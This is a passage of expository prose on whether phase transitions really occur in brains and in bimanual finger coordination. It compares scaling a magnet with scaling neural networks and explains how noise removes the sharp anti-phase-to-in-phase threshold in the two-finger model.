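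It is also unclear what an infinite brain would be. We can enlarge a magnet by adding atoms while keeping the density and the forces the same, but Butterfield and Bouatta acknowledge that most systems have no well-defined limit of this kind. Suppose each neuron contacts 1,000 others and activates each with probability 0.0005, so that it activates 0.5 neurons on average. If we double the number of neurons but not the contacts per neuron, this average stays at 0.5, and activity dies out quickly. If each neuron keeps contacting the same fraction of the brain, it now has 2,000 contacts and activates one neuron on average, which is the critical value. Whether the infinite version of a brain has a transition can therefore depend on how we enlarge it. It makes more sense to ask how far correlations extend in the actual brain, and how this changes when experimenters alter its activity.

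With two fingers, the idealisation is the absence of noise. The threshold at b/a = 1/4 is sharp only if nothing disturbs the fingers. With random disturbances of strength Q, the average time before they leave a stable anti-phase pattern grows roughly as

exp[(4b − a)² / (4bQ)]

With Q = 0.25 and a = 1, a standard approximation predicts that the fingers will stay in anti-phase for an average of about two hours at b = 1 and about 20 seconds at b = 0.5 before noise switches them to in-phase. Over a long enough time, they would almost always be in-phase at either value of b, so their long-run average would show no transition between the two corresponding movement rates.

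Noise is weak in a large magnet because independent fluctuations in its N atoms largely cancel, and the variance of their average falls as 1/N. The magnet therefore stays magnetised in one direction for an extremely long time. The fingers' movements still fluctuate visibly, although many neurons and muscle fibres take part, so the noise evidently does not cancel in the same way.

In the model with noise, people switch out of the anti-phase pattern when it lasts less time than they spend at each rate of movement. Keeping the metronome at each rate for several minutes instead of a few seconds should therefore make them switch at a lower rate. In the noise-free equation, waiting longer at a rate below the threshold would make no difference.
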